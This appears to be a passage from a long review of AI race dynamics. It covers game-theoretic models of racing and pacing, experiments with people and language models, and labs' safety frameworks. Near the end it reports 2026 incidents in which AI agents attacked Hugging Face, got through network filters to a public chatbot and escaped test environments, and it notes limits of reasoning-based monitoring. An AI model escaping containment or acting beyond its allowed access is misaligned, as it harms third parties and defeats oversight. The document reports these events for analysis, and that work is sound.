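A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve very quickly, since slow improvement would let others keep up. But rapid improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, and losing control of a system able to defeat the world's armies would be especially dangerous. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people directing the system could use it to overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

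Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. Inspections could give a state that much confidence even if they sometimes missed a violation. In a prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections would achieve nothing without a penalty for cheating.

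They also show how a state could build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence equally bad whether or not China controls it. The United States would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that reduced the chance of China going ahead to below 10% would change its choice.

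The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions in full. It is weaker if a government believes in the military prize but not in the danger of losing control, which Rendall and colleagues fear could happen. It also applies less well to companies, which don't expect rivals to bomb their data centres and might welcome the concentration of power that would threaten a democracy.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

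In the games described so far, players choose once or keep to one pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can reset their speed at any time, anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (full speed).

Each firm's capability is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. The firms face a risk of disaster only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the risk, because the existing models are still too capable for the available safeguards.

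"Racing" means always going at full speed. "Pacing" means that a firm that is behind catches up while the leader usually waits, and the two then advance together at the speed of the threshold.

Suppose the firms discount future profits at 10% a year, their profits grow by 4% a year if both race, and the threshold rises at half their maximum speed. If both pace instead, their profits grow by 2% a year with no risk, which is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 years of current profit to each firm. With a constant hazard of 1% a year above the threshold, racing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04 + 0.01) = 14.3 years of current profit. With a hazard of 5%, it is worth 9.1.

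Which outcomes are stable also depends on how one firm's progress affects the other. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 12% and lowers its rival's by 8%, so that each firm's profits grow by a net 4% when both race.

| Hazard above the threshold | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Which is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 12.5 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 5% a year | 12.5 | 9.1 | Both |
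| 8% a year | 12.5 | 7.1 | Only pacing |

The boundaries are at hazards of 2% and 6%. Profits grow 2 percentage points faster when both firms race than when both pace, so below a 2% hazard the firms value the extra growth more than the safety they give up. In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g) times the net growth rate.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival keeps advancing. At half speed, it loses 6 percentage points of growth, half of the 12% that comes from its own progress. So if its rival always races, racing is its best reply until the hazard reaches 6%. Above 6%, permanent racing is no longer stable. A firm with a small lead would gain by staying at the threshold until its rival caught up, because no firm would be above the threshold in the meantime.

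Between 2% and 6%, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Both prefer pacing, which is stable because each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once. If both are already racing, neither can reach the better outcome just by slowing down, though a firm that tries may not lose much. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh that uses other figures, a leader expects a payoff of 0.345 if it keeps racing. If it slows down until its rival draws level, it expects 0.370 if the rival then paces and 0.340 if the rival doesn't. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace.

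Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the firms are already far above the threshold, pausing means losing years of growth while the hazard remains. In the example, with a hazard of 5%, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about six years. If it took longer, they would do better to keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

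Firms give up less by holding back when safety progress is faster. If the threshold rose at 80% of the firms' maximum speed instead of 50%, pacing would be worth 14.7, more than the 14.3 from racing at a hazard of 1%. Pacing would then be stable at a hazard where previously only racing was. The model assumes that firms can't affect how fast the threshold rises and that they know exactly where it is. Real developers can fund safety research, but they don't know which model will be the first that nobody can make safe.

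### When only outsiders lose

At a hazard of 1%, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms are better off racing than they would be if both paced. Each gets 14.3 by racing and would get 12.5 by pacing, so an agreement to slow down would reduce each firm's value by about an eighth.

A hazard of 1% a year adds up to nearly a 10% chance of disaster within ten years. That is a substantial risk to society, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace in more cases if they gave any weight to society's losses.

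From the outside, this race would look the same as one in which the firms were trapped. Executives could truthfully say that their rivals would keep going if they stopped. But it would be misleading to add that they all wished they could slow down, at least where profits are concerned. Better communication or inspection wouldn't help, because the firms have no better outcome to coordinate on. To slow the race, someone would have to change their payoffs, for instance by making them liable for harm to others, or impose a limit they didn't want.

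### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

Firms can respond to each other immediately only if they can see each other's progress. But AI companies have internal models that they haven't released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a version in which a new model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay.

A firm that breaks away from pacing can race in secret until its rival notices and starts racing too. The rival can't close the lead the first firm has gained, because both are now at full speed. The threat of a race still deters cheating, but less so the longer the rival takes to respond.

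In the example, if the hazard is 3% a year, pacing is stable with any delay up to about 3.4 years. At 2.2%, where the firms only slightly prefer pacing, a delay of eight months is enough to make it unstable. Above 6%, pacing is stable however long the delay, and below 2% it is never stable.

Secrecy can therefore recreate something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would prefer to pace but each would gain by cheating. With these figures and a one-year delay, this happens only when the hazard is between 2% and about 2.3%. The range would be wider if a lead were worth more. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an independent evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

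## How much can one developer change by holding back?

In race models, a developer loses ground by holding back. In most of them, the risk also falls when one developer slows down or leaves, although people often take the models to show that one developer cannot change the risk alone. The risk falls by a lot if there are few competitors and by a little if there are many.

Two of the models described earlier, the RAND game and Polborn's 2025 model, support the claim, but only because they assume that the least careful player creates all the danger.

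### Leaving a race of five teams

One team has more influence in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. They calculate the risk only for teams that all follow the same strategy, but the model's rules also determine the risk if one team chooses differently. If no team knows any team's capability, and µ (the importance of ability) and e (enmity) are both 1, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n. Five teams therefore choose 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

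If one of the five teams commits to total safety, its score is its capability minus 1, which can't be more than zero. The other four compete almost as if it weren't there, and choose a safety level of about 0.25. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds every rival's by more than 0.75, which happens about once in 5,000 races. Its commitment lowers the risk to 75%.

| Teams before and after one leaves | Risk before | Risk after | Reduction in percentage points |
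|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 9 | 90% | 89% | 1 |
| 5 and 4 | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| 3 and 2 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| 2 and 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 |

When one of n teams leaves the race, the risk of disaster falls by 1/(n(n − 1)), so a team's influence shrinks quickly as the field grows. With two teams, one departure removes the risk, because the remaining team has nobody to beat and so no reason to cut safety. With five teams, one departure lowers the risk by five percentage points. That is little compared with what all five could achieve together, but it is a very large effect for one organisation to have on the chance of a worldwide disaster.

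In a two-team race, a careful team can greatly reduce the risk without dropping out. Suppose it commits to total safety and its rival knows this. If the rival's safety level is s, the rival wins with probability 1 − s²/2, and winning is worth s to it. The rival therefore does best by choosing s of about 0.82, which maximizes the product of the two. It becomes much more careful because it can now win most races without giving up much safety. The careful team still wins a third of the time, and the risk falls from 50% to about 12%.

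The careful team's own expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so in this case the team benefits from restraint even if the rival promises nothing. But the commitment has to be binding, because once the rival had raised its safety level to 0.82, the careful team would do better still by lowering its own.

A team's departure can also increase the risk. In the earlier example where five teams are safer than two (µ = 5, e = 0.5), going from three teams to two raises the risk from 1.6% to 3.0%.

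These calculations assume that a departing team's staff and money leave the race with it. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, expects rivals to take over most of both. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says he thinks progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his worries about AI stayed away from AI companies, because plenty of others want to win and would take the investment and much of the talent. He also says Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it alone dropped out.

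Karnofsky has a large financial stake in this question, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. Even so, he doesn't say that leaving the frontier would have no effect. He would like AI to move more slowly, all else equal, but he thinks a careful company can do more good by staying.

### One careful lab among three

Gan calculates what one lab's restraint would achieve. In his main scenario, three racing labs each use 50% of their computing power to make models more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. One lab then commits to using less, and the other two respond in whatever way suits them best.

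| Careful lab's research share | Share its rivals choose | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three have the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit it achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but in the first row the lab still lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 75% to 57%. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own conduct. The lab accounts for a third of the hazard at the start, so the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals didn't slow down.

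Under strict restraint, the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33% to about 1%, and the lab would end up about a fifth worse off by Gan's formula for a lab's payoff. Each rival would be roughly twice as well off, with less danger and better odds of winning.

Milder restraint would hurt a lab far less. A lab that cut its research share to 10% would finish about ten months after its rivals but still have a 19% chance of winning. By the same formula, it would be only about 1% worse off, because the lower risk of catastrophe almost makes up for the smaller chance of winning. The overall risk would fall by 7 percentage points. This result depends on the scenario's high level of danger and on the lab valuing its own survival as much as Gan assumes.

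In Gan's model, rivals may speed up or slow down when one lab drops back, whereas a common objection to holding back assumes they would speed up. The contest among the remaining labs becomes closer, so a little extra speed changes a rival's odds of winning more. But each rival is also more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes speed less attractive.

Which effect is larger depends on the size of the prize. Let Π be the prize, B what a lab is worth without it, and N the number of labs. If one lab slows down slightly, the others slow down too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. That threshold is 0 for two labs, so a single rival always slows down too. It is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five.

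In the main scenario, the prize is exactly three times B, which puts the three labs on the boundary. The other two labs ignore a small change in one lab's pace but slow down after a large one, as the table shows. With four labs and the same prize, the others would have a reason to speed up if one lab slowed down slightly, although in Gan's four-lab race they already spend as much as they can on research.

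### A rival that also wants to survive

In the two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's influence depends on whether it is ahead, because only the leader's distance above the safety threshold creates a hazard. The firm that is behind does not reduce the current danger by slowing down. Slowing down may even do harm, because a leader is less willing to wait for a rival that takes longer to catch up.

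A leader can reduce the danger, but only temporarily if its rival keeps racing. Suppose its lead equals six months of full-speed progress and the threshold rises at half the firms' maximum speed. If the leader advances only as fast as the threshold, its rival catches up after a year. The outcome then depends on the rival, but it too would lose all its future profits in a disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh use this shared interest to derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit holds in every equilibrium in which neither firm could gain by changing its plans at any stage. They work backwards from a date when the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold.

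1. From that date on, each firm can be sure of at least the payoff from an all-out race, because it can always choose to race.
2. Suppose firm B pauses before that date. Firm A now decides alone how far capability runs ahead of safety. Since a disaster would end A's profits, A has a reason to wait for safety to catch up. Any disaster that A avoids, B avoids as well, so B can be sure of a higher payoff than all-out racing would give it.
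3. At a still earlier date, A can pause and rely on B's caution in the same way. B now has more to lose than in a race, so A's guaranteed payoff rises as well.

Repeating these steps gives a minimum payoff that each firm must receive in any equilibrium. A path that is too dangerous couldn't provide that minimum, so the firms would not follow it. The outcome for a firm that pauses therefore doesn't depend entirely on what its rival does.

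But the ceiling has limited practical use. The proof holds only if the safety threshold rises at more than half the firms' maximum speed and the firms discount future profits faster than their progress raises them. The numerical example in the previous section meets neither condition. If an all-out race is an equilibrium, the ceiling is also at least as high as the risk from that race, so it rules out dangerous paths only when the hazard is high enough to make permanent racing unstable.

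The argument also depends on the rival recognising the danger. Karnofsky thinks too many people building AI don't believe in the risks, or may not care about them. A pause would give a rival that doesn't take the risks seriously a chance to get ahead and no reason to be careful.

### Sharing methods and evidence

In these models, a developer affects the danger only through its own speed or precautions. A real developer can also change what its rivals know and do. Karnofsky names three ways: inventing inexpensive safety measures that others might adopt, trying out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and gathering evidence about what advanced AI can do.

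Gan also calculates how much shared safety methods could reduce the risk. If every lab's safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their current pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. A lab whose published methods had this effect would reduce the risk about as much as if it cut its own research share to between 5% and 10%, without having to fall behind. But a 25% improvement across the whole industry is a lot to expect from one lab.

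Rivals are most likely to copy measures that require little sacrifice. For example, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons.

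Evidence of danger has proved harder to use. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that if nobody can make very advanced AI safe, the company's role would be to provide as much evidence of this as possible and warn the world's institutions, so that they could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Anthropic expected to need large models to produce this evidence.

Three years later, Anthropic had large models but no clear evidence of how dangerous they were. It had hoped to use test results to persuade other companies and governments to act once a model became dangerously capable. But its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models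 are available by the time such studies finish. Better tests would make a developer's warnings more persuasive even if competition stayed as fierce.

### The "race to the top"

A company can also try to make its rivals compete on safety. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which one company publicly adopts a safety practice, others feel pressure to match it, and the practice becomes an industry standard or a law. Karnofsky thinks part of the pressure comes from recruitment, because a company with a reputation for responsibility can attract people its rivals also want.

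Anthropic's main attempt to influence other developers was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first frontier safety framework. Such a framework describes how a developer will test its most capable models and what safeguards it will add as they become more dangerous. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frameworks. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that many of the companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

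The timing fits the theory, but Anthropic wasn't the only influence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that METR introduced the idea, helped develop Anthropic's policy, and published a broader proposal later the same month. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Governments had become involved by then, and sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Anthropic's example probably made it harder for other developers to dismiss the idea as impractical, but some of them might have adopted it anyway.

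A framework also doesn't necessarily make a company safer. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that many of the measures are voluntary and that frameworks often don't connect a model's capabilities to the harm it could do. It cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, nearly three years after Anthropic's first policy.

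Companies can copy lower standards too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, another GovAI analysis, finds that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their frameworks that they take competitors' models into account. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, they may lower their own, reasoning that strict safeguards at one company achieve little when a similar model is available without them. One careless developer could therefore weaken precautions across the industry.

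Acceptance of military work may be a norm that spread in this direction. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on such work between 2024 and 2026 and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. They may have been following each other, or all responding to the same customers.

Anthropic's 2026 policy could encourage developers to copy either stronger safeguards or weaker commitments. The company promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost, which Williams and Freund welcome as support for a race to the top. But it also dropped its commitment to pause, and they worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

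The best evidence for the theory is in legislation. Anthropic reports, as do Williams and Freund, that the voluntary frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. A law also applies to companies that would never have chosen to copy Anthropic. In this respect, these laws mainly require developers to write and publish a framework, so their direct effect on the danger may be modest.

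In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, accuses AI companies of stalling meaningful regulation for years. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund write, more mildly, that if Anthropic believes the main obstacle is the lack of collective action, it should be more active in asking for stronger rules. Competition is a poor excuse for not asking, because a company can do so without slowing down.

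### The effect of adding a competitor

A safety-minded company has to be at or near the frontier to influence its rivals in most of these ways, and it adds to the competition by getting there. Critics of Anthropic argue that this added competition does more harm than the company's example does good. They think Anthropic has greatly increased the risk, so they don't see it as powerless.

The 2013 model can be used to estimate how much good a new competitor would have to do to make up for joining. With µ and e both equal to 1, a fifth team that behaves like the others raises the risk from 75% to 80%. To offset this, its influence would have to make the eventual winner about one-sixteenth less likely to cause a disaster, for instance through safety methods that slow nobody down, and by more than that if the other teams reacted by hurrying. A team that joined a single careful developer would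 raise the risk from zero to 50%, and would have to eliminate the danger completely to offset this. The case for entering is therefore stronger in a crowded field, where one more competitor adds less risk.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off": safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but excessive caution would leave the most careful researchers working on models far behind the frontier. The company argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had put safety research ahead of releasing it publicly until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

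In a forum discussion of that document, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a sympathetic reader's most important disagreements were about how likely the strategy was to accelerate the race and how bad that would be. A later post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier.

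Karnofsky's prediction that progress would slow only slightly without people like him implies that they have also sped it up only slightly. That may be true of one more company in a field that already has several, but it is less convincing for the years when there were fewer. *Core views on AI safety* says that members of Anthropic's future founding team worked out scaling laws, which showed that larger models trained on more data improve predictably, and that the team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. How much this work hastened the race depends on how soon someone else would have built a model of that size. Google had invented the underlying design, but it fully committed to such models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

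## Do people and companies cut safety when they are racing?

People racing each other for money in an experiment took risks more than half the time, and more often when their rival had just taken one. AI companies have made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. But in 2026 OpenAI held back some of its most important training, although no rival had promised to do the same. Companies' safety decisions depend on how dangerous they think their own models are, as well as on competition.

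### A race for a two-pound prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 of the 471 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. Each represented a company in a technological race against one other participant.

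In every round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round: 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

Only the winner then risked a "setback" that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

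The table shows what players could expect to earn in a race of average length (nine rounds) if each stuck to one option, and how often people actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

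When the maximum risk is 10%, a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who both play safe. At 60% and 90%, the players are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other's choice and both prefer the outcome in which both are safe. The payoffs would form a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk were between about 13% and 52%, and none of the groups had a maximum in that range.

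Players could mix the two options, which may help explain why they still chose Unsafe so often when always doing so carried a 90% risk. Someone who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead of a rival who always chooses Safe. Even in the 90% group, that one choice adds only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

### Copying the rival

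Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. Participants had first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, and their picks did not predict how they raced.

The rival's last move predicted players' choices better. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

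The size of the copying effect also depends on the method. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.9 in one analysis. In another, which allowed each group of players to have its own overall level of recklessness, it multiplied the odds by 1.3, just short of statistical significance. But the players were strangers matched at random, so two reckless players in a pair may well have become reckless by reacting to each other.

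The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the study's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report, without giving percentages, that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In their most detailed analysis, this holds clearly only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. In that case, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when they left out players' first moves. After both players had chosen Unsafe, leaders were if anything more likely to do so again. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so reckless players often end up in front, which makes it hard to tell how being in front affects their choices.

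The apparent effect of the maximum risk is uncertain too. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven language models in the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They had each model race against copies of itself and compared the models with the human participants.

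| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Its position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
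| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano was about as reckless as people on average, but it didn't react to its rival as they did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People varied much more than any single model. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's into two.

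Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of rivals grew, contrary to what most race models would predict. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is a poor test of those predictions.

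With three or more players, GPT-5-nano did take more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it instead took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect this happened for the same reason as in the human data, which is that players get into the lead by choosing Unsafe.

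The instructions affected the models' choices more than any feature of the race did. Describing the executive as very bold rather than very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents manage part of its development might therefore get the level of caution it asked for, however close its rivals were.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make a plausible series of choices without keeping track of who is winning.

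### What these games leave out

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people behaved in a race but not whether racing made them cut safety. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed its technology alone. Unsafe also paid more in each round, so some participants might have chosen it even without a rival.

The harm in the game also fell only on the player who caused it. In the AI race, much of the harm would fall on other people, so developers may have less reason to be careful than the participants did. But companies have safety staff, customers and regulators, and their leaders stand to lose far more than £2.

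Players also saw their exact risk on the screen after every round. AI developers have to estimate theirs, and they may disagree about it or find out too late that they were wrong. The experiment leaves out this uncertainty, which turned out to be important for OpenAI in 2026.

### A safety rule that depends on rivals

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. The version of April 15, 2025 includes a section on what OpenAI may do if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reasons that this could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". If OpenAI rigorously confirms that it has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only under three conditions:

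- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

The reasoning is a conditional form of the claim that one developer cannot change the risk alone. It makes most sense for misuse, because someone who wants help building a biological weapon will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. It makes much less sense for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a second badly controlled model adds danger however careless the first developer was. OpenAI's clause covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, where the main worry is losing control.

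The condition about staying more protective limits how far standards could fall. Two companies that followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, but both could lower their standards to just above those of a careless third company. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

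In the same framework, OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a model with "Critical" abilities, the most dangerous level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework therefore allows OpenAI to hold back on its own as well as to follow a careless rival.

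In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it was also facing competition from rivals. But its test results were ambiguous, which would have made it just as hard for a company with no rivals to decide when to stop.

### Shorter and narrower tests

The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. Competition is an obvious explanation, because longer testing delays a model's release.

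In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gave a different reason for changing how it tests. It said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. It would rely on a growing set of automated tests and add slower "deep dives" by experts. An automated test can take less time than an expert review without being worse, so the length of a review is only a rough measure of safety effort. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out competition, because the company chooses how often to release models and its rivals' releases give it a reason to hurry.

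Some cuts have more to do with a different view of the danger than with racing. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped persuasion from the abilities the company must test for, along with the related risk that models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to address persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and by investigating misuse. Fortune pointed out that persuasive chatbots aren't necessarily dangerous, since one study found that they could lead people to question conspiracy theories. Even if OpenAI was wrong to drop persuasion, that doesn't mean pressure from a rival caused the decision.

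### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped using its most capable models for research tasks that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI announced wider measures on August 18. By then it also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards. TechSpot reported that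 OpenAI had also slowed the release of Astra because of its cyber abilities.

OpenAI wrote that the measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If the monitoring system raises a serious alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that this reasoning isn't always an accurate account of their aims.

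The slowdown was partial. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stressed that it was not a development freeze, and some training of Astra continued under the new rules.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI announced this wider pause on September 25. The pause ended on October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

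According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the model's escape in September, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. The monitoring caught the escape, as OpenAI's safety argument had assumed it would, but the argument had also wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet.

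No government had ordered OpenAI to pause training. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were also restricting releases by offering some models to selected partners first. This makes misuse by the public harder while a company fixes problems, but it does not protect against a model that escapes from the developer's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did.

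### Did rivals get ahead?

In August, Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, didn't follow OpenAI's example. It argued in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

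Anthropic slowed some of its work after its own models escaped from test environments. The Beijing newspaper article reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused nonessential training. So we can't simply count OpenAI's delay as time Anthropic gained.

A later Anthropic or Google release would not by itself show that the pauses let a rival get ahead, since these companies had been overtaking one another before anyone paused. Showing that would require knowing when OpenAI would otherwise have released its models. Customers would have noticed little during the September pause, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running.

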